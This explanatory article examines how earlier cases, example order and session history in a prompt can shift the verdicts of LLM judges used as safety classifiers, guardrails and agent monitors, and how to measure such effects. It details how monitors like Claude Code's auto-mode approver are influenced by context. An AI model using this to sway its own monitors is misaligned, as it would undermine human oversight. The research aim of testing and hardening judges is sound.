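# Recency and example-order effects in language model judges used for safety oversight

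## What is a language model judge, and where does it meet earlier cases?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, used to grade, compare or classify text or behaviour. For example, it might classify a comment as breaking or following a forum's rules, or pick the better of two answers to a question. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, where they looked for a cheaper substitute for the people who rate chatbot answers. People have since started using LLM judges in safety work, where the verdicts help decide which models count as safe, which posts stay online and which actions an AI agent may take.

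People who judge one case after another sometimes let earlier cases affect later judgments. A doctor who has recently treated a rare disease may suspect it too readily in the next patient, a tendency psychologists call availability bias. Anyone who relies on LLM judges has a practical reason to ask whether they have a similar weakness. The comparison needs care because most LLM judges, unlike doctors, keep no memory of earlier cases. An earlier case can affect their judgment only if a person or program includes it as text in their input.

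### What goes in and what comes out

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, write the judge's task as a function. With one letter changed for clarity, it is:

(Y, E, F) = J(T, C, X, R)

J is the judge, X is the item being judged, and C is the criteria, which for a safety judge means a policy. T is the type of evaluation: judging one item alone, comparing two, or ranking a whole list. R is an optional reference, such as a correct solution to a maths problem. The outputs are Y, the result (a label, a score or a ranking); E, an explanation; and F, feedback on how to improve the item. The formula has no separate term for other cases. Li and colleagues treat examples as a supplement to the criteria, though real prompts often contain many of them.

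A prompt is the text that the model receives. In the template in Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for developers, it consists of an instruction, the message to check and a list of twelve unsafe categories, from hate to privacy. The judge returns a yes or no, the categories that the message violates and, if there is a violation, an optional explanation. A second version of the template asks for a risk level from 0 to 3 instead, so that a platform can block high-risk messages and have a human review users with many medium-risk ones. The wording of the prompt can change the verdict. The judge passes a comment that recommends investing in gold when the prompt only lists the categories, but flags it when the prompt defines "specialized advice" to include financial advice. This change is intended, because it follows from a clearer policy.

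*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of a downloadable safety judge, explains that a traditional classifier infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples without being given its text, so a new policy requires retraining. The newer judge takes the policy and the content together and returns a conclusion with its reasoning, so a developer can change the rules by editing the text. OpenAI has since published safety policies for teenage users as ready-made prompts. Because the judge takes its rules from the prompt, anything else in the prompt may also affect the verdict.

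### Where judges do safety work

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) names three main safety uses for language model judges: offline benchmarking, automated red-teaming and online guardrailing. In benchmarking, researchers give a model a set of harmful requests and a judge scores how it responds. In *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a test framework for groups of AI agents, a judge gives each agent 0 if it refused an attack, 0.5 if it planned harmful steps without taking them, and 1 if it took them. In automated red-teaming, a program searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and a judge has to determine which attempts worked.

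Guardrails operate while people are using the system. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, which a slower reasoning judge then reviews. Judges can also grade answers during training. The model writes an answer, the judge scores it, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score well. If the judge has a consistent bias, the model may learn it.

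A safety monitor is an LLM judge that checks an AI system's outputs or actions for harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that many programmers now use. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Normally it asks the user before doing anything risky, but users accept 93% of these requests and stop paying attention. In auto mode, a monitor handles the approvals instead. It gives a quick yes or no on each action that simpler rules have not already allowed, and reasons at length only about the actions that the quick check flags. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company scheduled auto mode to become the default for new sessions in most of its apps, on three of its paid plans, in late October 2026.

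### Why "recently seen" means "in the prompt"

What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and ordinary use does not change. Everything else the model can draw on must be in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text the model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic compares it to a working memory. Its size is counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The largest windows of Anthropic's models hold a million tokens, enough for about 35,000 posts of 100 characters at the company's usual rate of 3.5 characters per token.

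For a judge with fixed weights and settings, then, the chance of each verdict depends on the text c in the window and on nothing that happened in earlier calls:

Pr(verdict | c, all earlier calls) = Pr(verdict | c)

Two calls with the same text can produce different verdicts because models usually generate text with some randomness, but earlier calls do not change the probability of each verdict.

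Developers send text to a model through an API, an interface between programs. To continue a conversation, they send the whole of it again with every request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* and OpenAI's *Conversation state* both use the word "stateless" for this. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but the model still has no memory of its own. The stored text goes back into the model's context window with each request, and OpenAI bills the earlier text as input again.

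A fresh context is a new conversation that contains only the instructions and the item to be judged. If a judge gets a fresh context for every item, earlier items can't affect its verdict unless an operator retrains it on its own past verdicts. Retraining changes the weights, so old cases can influence new ones without appearing in the prompt, but this process is slow and has little to do with what the judge read a minute ago. Recent cases can therefore influence a judge only if someone has designed the system to put them in its context window.

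### Four routes into the prompt

Suppose a football club runs an online forum. Its policy forbids threats and forbids posting people's whereabouts to intimidate them, but it allows insults and rough humour. After a lost match a member writes: "Somebody should teach that referee a lesson. He parks behind the clubhouse every Saturday." In a fresh context, the judge receives only the instructions, the policy and these two sentences, and it could reasonably decide either that the post breaks the policy or that it doesn't.

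The operator may first add demonstrations, which are worked examples placed in the judge's prompt with their correct verdicts. "I'll be waiting for you outside, ref" might be there as a violation, and "That ref needs a guide dog" as permitted abuse. Such examples clarify what a written policy leaves vague, in this case how direct a threat has to be. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends a few good examples for accuracy and consistency, and advises developers to vary them so that the model does not pick up unintended patterns. The examples must also appear in some order. LM Studio, whose software runs models on a user's own machine, provides a sample prompt in *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) with room for two violations followed by two permitted texts. An operator who keeps that layout will put two harmless comments directly above the comment being judged every time. Any effect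 of this order would be the same for every comment on the forum, so comparing comments would not reveal it. Examples also cost money, and the three sample judgments that Zheng and colleagues tried made each call four times as expensive.

Session history, by contrast, consists of earlier items in the same conversation and the judge's own verdicts on them. Suppose the judge works through the whole post-match thread in one conversation and has flagged eleven of the last twelve comments when it reaches the one about the referee. Nobody has checked those eleven verdicts. According to Anthropic, the API also keeps the reasoning behind earlier answers by default on recent Claude models, so the judge's context may include its earlier reasoning as well as its verdicts.

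Some operators let history build up because they want the fifth insult in a thread treated like the first, and others do so because nobody thought to start a new conversation. The most obvious reason to put many items into one context is cost. Anthropic estimates that a platform with a billion posts a month, at 100 characters each, would pay $2,860 for the input if it used the small model Claude Haiku 5.5. That figure covers only the posts. Sending 1,000 tokens of instructions and policy with every post would add $100,000 at the same price, while sending them once for every fifty posts would add $2,000. Discounts for repeated text would narrow the gap. Anthropic suggests such shared prompts where moderation need not be immediate, and warns that large ones may slightly lower quality. The judge then assesses each comment with the earlier and later comments in its context, along with its own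 previous findings. The word "batch" can mislead here, because the service in Anthropic's *Batch processing* also accepts many requests at once but handles each one independently, in a fresh context.

Demonstrations and session history can look identical in a prompt. Anthropic's API accepts earlier "assistant" turns that the model never wrote, so an operator can format demonstrations as a conversation that never took place. The difference is that the operator chose and checked the verdicts in the demonstrations, while the judge produced those in the session history as it judged earlier cases.

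A precedent is a past case retrieved from a store and shown to the judge beside the new one. For the referee comment, a search program might find three old posts about officials and car parks, each with the decision a moderator recorded. The practice is older than language models, and it appeals to people because similar cases get similar treatment. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement for refund desks, warranty services and claims teams, which all have a written policy, a stream of requests and a record of past decisions. The paper calls the new request the target and the decision recorded for a precedent its label, and it notes that a label can be wrong. Demonstrations can be wrong too, but an operator picks those once and can read them through, whereas the search program picks new precedents for every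 item based on their resemblance to it. The system can also pass the judge earlier scores. If a small classifier has already given the referee comment a 2 out of 3 and the system includes that number, the judge sees another assessment of the comment before making its own.

An operator can leave out demonstrations, history and precedents, but still has to present the item itself in some order. Suppose the member later added, "A lesson in the offside rule, I mean." A forum program may export the thread oldest first, so that the judge reads the joke last, or newest first, so that it reads the remark about the car park last. When a judge compares two answers, one of them has to come first. The operator also chooses where to put the material relative to the instructions. For long inputs, Anthropic advises putting the documents at the top of the prompt, above the question.

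For a safety monitor, the item is often a long record of what an agent has done, and this history is easily confused with the monitor's own history. The Claude Code monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands from the session, but Anthropic removes the agent's commentary and the results of its commands so that neither can sway the monitor's judgement. The user's messages are evidence of what the user authorised, so they belong to the item, and the monitor would judge worse without them. Hagag and colleagues include in their framework both a stateless monitor that checks each action separately and a "guardian" agent that takes the history into account.

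### Recency, primacy, assimilation and contrast

An order effect is a change in the verdict caused only by rearranging what the judge reads. A recency effect is an order effect in which whatever the judge read last has extra influence. For example, the judge passes the referee comment when the offside joke comes at the end of the thread, but not when it comes at the beginning. A primacy effect gives extra influence to what came first, as when a judge that reads about the car park in the opening line treats the later joke as an excuse.

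Assimilation and contrast describe the direction in which other cases push a verdict. Assimilation moves it toward the verdicts on those cases, so that after eleven flagged comments the judge flags a twelfth that it would have passed in a fresh context. Contrast moves it away from them. After a run of explicit death threats, the referee comment looks mild and the judge passes it, just as a decent essay can lose marks for following a brilliant one. A verdict can show both assimilation and recency. Suppose a judge flags the referee comment when the violating examples come last in its prompt, and passes it when the permitted ones do. The verdict has moved toward the examples, which is assimilation, and the last examples have counted most, which is recency.

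## How does recent experience change clinicians' diagnoses?

Availability bias, a doctor's tendency to suspect a recently seen disease, is a form of assimilation. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described availability as "judging frequency by the ease with which instances come to mind" (quoted in Awanzo and Thompson, 2025, *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*). Judging this way usually works, since doctors have seen common diseases most often and recall them most easily. It fails when a disease is easy to recall for some other reason, such as having seen a case that morning. In Awanzo and Thompson's example, a physician who often attends heart attacks may mistake a torn aorta for a heart attack, while a physician who once missed a torn aorta may make the opposite mistake. Only two of the 16 articles in their review reported on the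 bias.

Most of the experimental evidence comes from doctors reading written cases. None of it concerns safety judgments, and only one of the studies below gave the cases to a language model.

### Look-alike diseases

Counting a doctor's mistakes after a memorable case is weak evidence that the case caused them, because some diseases are easy to confuse at any time. For example, a doctor who has seen neither disease for months can mistake coeliac disease, a reaction to gluten, for inflammatory bowel disease. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues addressed this problem in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), and several teams have since reused their method.

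Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) ran a later version with 62 residents (doctors in specialist training), reported in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*. They split the residents at random into two groups. In the first phase, each resident read six written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis, and rated how likely the diagnosis was to be correct. Four cases were filler. The other two were viral hepatitis and inflammatory bowel disease for one group, and a heart attack and Wernicke's encephalopathy, a brain disorder, for the other. In the second phase, which the researchers presented as an unrelated study, all the residents diagnosed the same eight new cases. Four cases resembled the first group's diseases and four resembled the second group's, but the correct diagnosis was always a different disease.

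Each group thus serves as the other's control. The coeliac case reads the same for everyone, and chance decided who had just read about inflammatory bowel disease. If those residents give that answer more often than the others, the earlier case is the likely reason. The size of the bias is a difference between two rates:

bias = Pr(earlier diagnosis | look-alike case, exposed) − Pr(earlier diagnosis | same case, not exposed)

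In the 2010 experiment, 36 residents in Rotterdam, 18 in their first year and 18 in their second, diagnosed the cases on a quick impression. As the theory predicts, the second-years did worse on cases that resembled something they had just read, scoring 1.55 out of 4 against 2.19 on the rest, and gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often. The first-years did the opposite, scoring 2.03 on the similar cases and 1.42 on the rest, so there was no effect overall. Perhaps doctors start to rely on resemblance only once they have some experience, but two groups of 18 provide only weak evidence for this.

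The residents then went through the look-alike cases again, analysing the findings systematically, and the second-years' score rose to 2.03. They did not reconsider the other cases, so some of the gain may have come just from a second look.

Reading about a disease can mislead doctors, just as seeing a patient with it can. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about one of two infections and diagnosed a set of cases six hours later. They correctly diagnosed 56% of the cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 70% of the cases that resembled the other one.

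Other attempts to find availability bias have failed. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, used the same method with 117 residents at three hospitals and found no significant effect of exposure. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning*, wrote cases with equal evidence for two diagnoses, such as pneumonia and a clot in the lung, so that even a slight bias should be visible. They tested about a hundred medical students, emergency residents and senior emergency physicians. Without an earlier case to influence them, participants chose the first diagnosis of the pair 47% of the time. After a closely similar case of that disease, they chose it 36% of the time. The change was not significant, and availability bias would have produced an increase. Any related earlier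 case helped the students by making them more likely to name one of the two plausible diseases instead of something else.

### Knowledge as protection

Differences in what doctors know may explain part of this unevenness. After the 62 residents had made their diagnoses, Mamede and colleagues tested their knowledge of the diseases involved. The residents saw findings on a screen one at a time and had two seconds to decide whether each belonged to a given disease. The researchers used the answers on findings that distinguish a disease from similar ones to divide the residents into a more knowledgeable half and a less knowledgeable half.

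On the four exposed cases, the less-informed residents gave the earlier diagnosis 0.97 times on average, and the better-informed residents gave it 0.35 times. On the unexposed cases, the averages were close, at 0.61 and 0.52. Exposure raised this error by 58% among the less-informed residents, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Across all 62 residents, exposure again made no significant difference. Both groups spent about the same time on each case, so extra deliberation does not explain why the better-informed residents did better.

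Residents who know more may also differ in other ways, so a stronger test is to teach residents the knowledge and then measure its effect. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, trained 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. Each resident spent two hours on one family of diseases, either those that cause chronic diarrhoea or those that cause jaundice. They listed the findings for and against each candidate diagnosis, identified those that distinguish between candidates, and compared their lists with experts' lists. A week later, they read a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or hepatitis, mixed in with filler, and then diagnosed six cases of similar-looking diseases, three from each family.

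The diagnoses fall into four groups by training and exposure. The earlier-diagnosis columns show in how many of three cases a resident gave the diagnosis that the exposed residents had just read.

| | Accuracy, exposed | Accuracy, not exposed | Earlier diagnosis, exposed | Earlier diagnosis, not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on this family | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Trained on the other family | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

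Training raised accuracy by 0.16 on the exposed cases and by only 0.05 on the others, so it helped most where the earlier case was likely to mislead. Mamede and colleagues report that exposure lowered the unprotected residents' accuracy by 0.17, but that figure compares cases from a family the residents had not studied with cases from the family they had. The gap is 0.12 when only untrained cases are compared. The researchers chose the word "immunise" partly because the protection is specific. Studying jaundice did not protect a resident against mistakes about diarrhoea. Earlier courses that taught doctors about biases in general made them more aware of bias but largely failed to change their diagnoses.

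Written cases allow this control, but they are a poor guide to how often the bias causes harm. The researchers chose hard cases to leave room for error, and even the trained residents diagnosed only about 40% correctly. In real practice, an estimated 10% to 15% of diagnoses are wrong. The residents could not examine patients or order tests. They also saw the look-alike cases in the same session as the case meant to mislead them, a sequence that is rare on hospital wards.

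### In the emergency department

*The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) used records from 104 US veterans' hospitals, where 7,370 physicians saw patients who were short of breath in 416,720 visits. Physicians tested for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can cause breathlessness, in 9% of these visits. In the ten days after a physician diagnosed an embolism, their testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the usual rate.

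Ly compared each physician with the same physician's earlier behaviour, so differences between cautious and relaxed doctors cannot explain the rise. The patients' age and measured risk did not change. Diagnosing a collapsed lung, which also causes breathlessness, led to no significant rise in embolism tests, and diagnosing an embolism led to no significant rise in thyroid tests or hand X-rays. The change seems specific to the disease, as expected if availability is the cause. Ly found no significant increase after the tenth day, but the later estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect had ended.

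This is evidence that physicians ordered more tests, not that they misdiagnosed patients. Ly could not determine whether the extra tests were unnecessary or whether the physicians had been ordering too few before, in which case a recent embolism might be a useful reminder.

Jin, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Path Dependency in Physician Decisions*, also found assimilation in an emergency department. Physicians' treatment decisions for consecutive patients were positively correlated. The correlation was stronger when the two patients were similar, when the medical picture was uncertain, and when the physician was tired or less experienced.

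### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

Earlier decisions can also push later ones away. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied three professions that make long runs of yes-or-no decisions. Their basic model is:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + controls + error

Yₜ is 1 if the person says yes to the current case and 0 if not, and Yₜ₋₁ is the same for the previous case. The coefficient β₁ is the change in the probability of a yes when the previous answer was yes rather than no. If the cases come in random order and are judged only on their merits, β₁ should be zero. Assimilation would make it positive and contrast would make it negative. It was negative in all three professions.

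US immigration courts assign asylum cases to judges at random, and the judges hear them in order of arrival. In 150,357 decisions by 357 judges, a judge was 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case. The difference rose to 3.3 points when Chen and colleagues excluded judges who nearly always decide the same way and kept only pairs of cases of the same legal type heard on the same day. The chance of a grant was 5.5 points lower after two grants in a row than after two denials. The overall grant rate was 29%. The records don't show which decisions were right, but the estimate implies that about 1.6% of decisions in the narrower sample would have been different without the effect.

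In an experiment in India, bank loan officers reviewed real loan files in random order, six to a session. The researchers knew which loans had performed, so they could identify mistakes. Officers who were paid for every approval, good or bad, were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had just approved the previous one. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the drop was 23 points, but it shrank to 5 points when pay depended on being right.

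The baseball data are the largest and most exact. An umpire calls each pitch a strike or a ball according to where it crosses the plate, and a tracking system records its true position. Over about 1.5 million calls, with pitch location held constant, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call had been a strike. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone than for obvious ones.

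Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation. People underestimate how often streaks occur by chance, so a judge who has just seen a strong claim expects the next to be weaker before opening the file. The main alternative is a contrast effect in the narrower psychological sense, in which the second claim looks weak beside the first. If that were the cause, an outstanding claim should lower the next one's chances more than a barely adequate one would. In the asylum and loan data, the quality of the previous case made no difference after controlling for the previous verdict, which favours the gambler's fallacy. However, the measures of quality are imperfect, and the researchers do not rule out a contrast effect.

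The physicians in Jin and colleagues' study and the judges in this one moved in opposite directions, but in both studies the effect was stronger when the cases were similar and when the person deciding was inexperienced or uncertain about the case. These conditions predict the size of an earlier case's effect but not its direction. Anyone testing an LLM judge should look for effects in both directions, because assimilation on some items and contrast on others could cancel out in an average.

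### ChatGPT on the residents' cases

In *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) gave ChatGPT 42 written cases from five earlier bias experiments with 265 residents. Three of the experiments put misleading material in the case itself. One of these added details that pointed to the wrong disease, such as a father's stomach ulcer in the history of a patient with stomach cancer. The other two described the patient as aggressive, distrustful or otherwise difficult. The remaining two experiments, the 2010 one with look-alike cases and the one with Wikipedia entries, tested availability.

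Misleading material inside the case lowered ChatGPT 4.0's accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points and the residents' by 12. False clues at the start of the text cut ChatGPT 4.0's accuracy from 0.58 to 0.25, and the same clues at the end cut it to 0.34. The residents' accuracy fell from 0.54 to 0.39 with the clues at the start and to 0.44 with them at the end. Describing the patient as bad-tempered also lowered ChatGPT 4.0's accuracy, even though nothing in the description hinted at another disease.

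Earlier cases had no measurable effect on ChatGPT 4.0's diagnoses. It scored 0.75 on the 2010 cases whether or not it had just assessed a similar-looking case, and 0.50 on the other set whichever Wikipedia entry it had received. Residents' scores fell by 16 and 14 points in the same two experiments. ChatGPT's diagnoses stayed the same even when Schmidt and colleagues told it to keep the earlier cases in mind.

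This is the most direct comparison of people and a language model on availability bias, and it suggests that a model can diagnose a case without being influenced by an earlier one. But the test was small, with eight diagnoses in one availability experiment and four in the other. The 2010 human scores include only the second-years, and adding the first-years would have removed most of the contrast with ChatGPT. OpenAI released the models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in 2022 and 2023, and several generations have followed. The models were also prompted to give diagnoses without explanations, whereas many current judges reason at length before they answer. The result therefore cannot show that current safety judges ignore earlier cases, particularly when they have read dozens of them.

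### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

In both the human experiments and the worry about LLM judges, an earlier case that looks similar suggests an answer that is wrong for the new one, even if it was right for the earlier one. In Staal and colleagues' version, every diagnosis in the first phase was correct, and the risk lay in applying it to a later case. An LLM judge on a football forum could make the same mistake with a correctly labelled demonstration if a joke about waiting for the referee outside shares most of its words with a real threat. A search program might also retrieve near-copies with wrong labels as precedents, which adds a further risk.

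The analogy between clinicians and LLM judges breaks down on memory. The residents who had read a Wikipedia entry were still affected by it six hours later, and Ly's physicians tested more for ten days, without anyone reminding them of the earlier disease. An LLM judge carries nothing over between fresh contexts, but within a single conversation, the first comment of a long thread is still there word for word when the judge reaches the fiftieth, unless the operator's software has cut or summarised it. Time does not weaken that comment's influence, though the amount of text in between might.

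The difference also makes LLM judges easier to study. Researchers can't erase a resident's memory of reading about hepatitis, so Mamede and colleagues needed a second group of people to estimate what the first would have said without that reading. With an LLM judge, a researcher can delete the earlier case from the prompt and ask again.

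## How is an order effect told apart from noise and from legitimate learning?

Deleting an earlier case and asking an LLM judge again is easy, but a changed verdict doesn't necessarily show an order effect. The judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt. The earlier case may also contain real information that the judge can legitimately use.

### The basic test

Suppose an operator suspects that the post-match thread affects the verdict on the referee comment. The operator keeps the comment, the policy and the model's settings fixed, changes only the text that precedes the comment, and runs each version many times. Running one version against itself shows how often the verdict changes by chance. For a set of n comments, the simplest measure is the flip rate between context A and context B:

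F(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[vᵢ(A) ≠ vᵢ(B)]

Here vᵢ(A) is the verdict on comment i in context A, and the bracket counts 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 when they match. F(A, A) is the flip rate between two runs of the same prompt. Only the excess over it is evidence of an effect:

excess flip rate = F(A, B) − F(A, A)

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) applied this measure in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* to safety judges that read records of AI agents' actions. They rewrote the safety policy in ways that three annotators certified as preserving its meaning, and ran the original prompt three times to measure the noise. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the noise. For three of the four small judges, the most disruptive rewrite moved the policy's exceptions into a section at the front, so the disruption was an order effect. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no changes beyond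 the noise.

The excess flip rate has a blind spot on close calls. If the judge flags a comment half the time in context A, two runs of A disagree half the time. If context B raises the chance of a flag to 80%, a run of A and a run of B also disagree half the time (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5), so the excess is zero despite a large change. The signed shift catches it:

S(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ [pᵢ(B) − pᵢ(A)]

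In this formula, pᵢ(A) is the share of repeated runs in which the judge flags comment i in context A, and the shift in the example is 0.3. The signed shift misses changes that the flip rate detects when comments move in opposite directions and cancel out, so a careful test includes both measures. For example, when Yao and colleagues changed the labels on precedents from denial to approval in one set of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 approved 11 requests more often and 20 less often, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero.

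Demonstrations need something else, since four of them can stand in 24 different orders. The natural measure is the spread across those orders, or permutations:

spreadᵢ = standard deviation of pᵢ(π) over the orders π

Noise inflates this figure too. If the judge flags a comment half the time in every order, ten runs per order will produce a spread of about 0.16 by chance.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the formula. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had twelve models judge 63 items, including forum comments, either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. Each condition ran ten times. The most common verdict changed in 15.3% of the comparisons, while repeated runs of the same fresh prompt agreed with their majority 96.9% of the time, so noise explains only a small part of the change. But a history split evenly between "yes" and "no" moved the verdicts almost as far as one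 in which 90% of the answers were "no". A tester who compared only a "no" history with a fresh context would credit the earlier verdicts with an effect that any history might have produced. Separating the possible causes takes several comparisons:

| To isolate | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Fresh context | The same fresh context, run again |
| The presence of any history | Fresh context | Twelve earlier comments with verdicts |
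| The earlier verdicts | Twelve comments with verdicts | The same comments with the verdicts reversed |
| Order | Twelve comments with verdicts | The same comments and verdicts, rearranged |

The sign of a shift must also mean the same direction after every history. Temkit scores movement toward whichever answer dominated the history, so a positive score means a shift toward "yes" after mostly-"yes" histories but toward "no" after mostly-"no" histories. The average score after mostly-"no" histories was −0.113, which is a move away from "no" by the formula, but Temkit describes it as a move toward "no". A follow-up on two small models fits the formula better, since both became more likely to answer "yes" after either kind of history. The sizes of these shifts are therefore more dependable than their directions.

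### The noise floor

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answer even when its settings should remove randomness. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Many testers assume that a judge is repeatable at a temperature of zero, where the model should always pick the most probable next token. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested this assumption on an open-source safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool's code left the temperature unset, so the provider applied its default of 1.0, and borderline answers passed on some runs and failed on others, with disagreement of up to about 50% over 20 runs. Tamba made 690 calls under various settings, and one or two of the seven borderline items still got different verdicts under the most restrictive one, which allows only the top-ranked token. Anthropic has removed the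 temperature setting from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so operators using those models can't set it to zero.

Results are similar on general grading tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1.0 to zero cut the flip rate of GPT-4o mini from 13.3% to 2.8%, but that of GPT-4.1 mini only from 13.9% to 7.9%. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero and found flip rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A flip rate of 5% after a change of order would be strong evidence of an effect in the Haiku judge but no evidence of one in the Sonnet judge. Each judge therefore needs its own baseline, measured on the same items because flip rates also vary between items. Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of about 5% across all comparisons but about 40% across those where its verdict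 ever changed.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) attributes part of the remaining noise to servers processing requests in groups, because the grouping affects which version of the code runs. The numerical differences are tiny and change a verdict only when the judge gives two options nearly equal probability. Among 11 judges that compared the safety of two answers, between 0% and 5.7% of verdicts changed on a rerun at temperature zero. The share of comparisons that each model won moved by less than one percentage point, because the flips went both ways. An order effect that pushes most verdicts the same way would not average out. This noise does little harm to a ranking of models, but it can still decide whether one forum member's post stays up.

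Averaging repeated runs can recover a stable judgment from a noisy judge. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times each for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user. Raising the temperature from zero to 1.0 increased the typical spread of an answer's five scores from 0.07 to 1.01, but the correlation between the average scores and the intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88.

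Noise also makes some requests look like close calls when they aren't. Yao and colleagues chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in one, two or three of four fresh decisions. In 34 further decisions on each, only 24 of the 65 kept an approval rate between 25% and 75%. This is expected, because a request with a true approval rate of 10% has a 34% chance of looking like a close call after four decisions. To test whether close calls are more sensitive to order, researchers should select them with one set of runs and measure the order effect with another.

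### A moved threshold or a weaker judge

Suppose the judge flags more comments after a heated thread. It may have become stricter, or it may have become worse at recognising threats. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make such decisions, separates the two. It treats each comment as giving the judge some amount of evidence of harm, and the judge flags the comment if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Let H be the share of harmful comments that the judge flags and FA its false-alarm rate. Then:

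d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first quantity, d′, measures how well the judge tells harmful comments from harmless ones. The second, c, is the threshold, and a lower value means that the judge flags more readily. An invented test with 100 threats and 100 harmless comments shows how the two behave:

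| Judge | Threats flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a fresh context | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2 | 0 |
| Stricter | 93 | 31 | 81% | 2 | −0.5 |
| More lenient | 69 | 7 | 81% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Less able | 69 | 31 | 69% | 1 | 0 |

The stricter and the more lenient judge have the same accuracy, although the stricter one misses 7 threats and the more lenient one 31. If a history full of violations made one judge stricter and a history full of permitted comments made the other more lenient, a tester who looked only at accuracy would find no difference between the histories. Accuracy is also misleading on a real forum, where violations are rare. If 5% of comments are violations, the lenient judge is 92% accurate and the strict one 70%, but a judge that never flags anything is 95% accurate. A test should therefore report the false-alarm rate and the miss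 rate separately.

Flip rates can mislead for the same reason. A judge that flagged 1% of comments at random would agree with itself on 98% of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case, using AI answers translated into five languages. One judge, Command A, gave matching safety verdicts across languages 98.67% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha itself becomes unstable when nearly every verdict is the same, so the better remedy is a test set with plenty of both verdicts.

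*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used d′ and c to measure how instructions change a model's safety behaviour. It studied when 13 models refused requests rather than how they judged other systems, but refusing also means sorting harmful requests from harmless ones. Every model refused more readily when the instructions stressed refusing than when they stressed answering. After allowing for differences between models and in how clear the instructions were, the type of instruction accounted for 29% of the remaining variation in the threshold (c) and 8% of that in d′. If earlier cases affect judges as instructions affect refusals, most order effects should be shifts in the threshold, but this is a guess until someone measures both quantities in judges.

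This comparison works only if the temperature is the same in both contexts. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran 168,000 trials on factual questions with three models and found that changing the temperature altered both the models' threshold and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### When a shift is rational

A moved threshold can be the correct response to new information. Suppose that wording like "teach that referee a lesson" is three times as common in comments that break the policy as in comments that don't. How likely the referee comment is to be a violation also depends on the base rate b, the share of all comments that are violations. By Bayes' theorem:

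Pr(violation | wording) = 3b / (3b + 1 − b)

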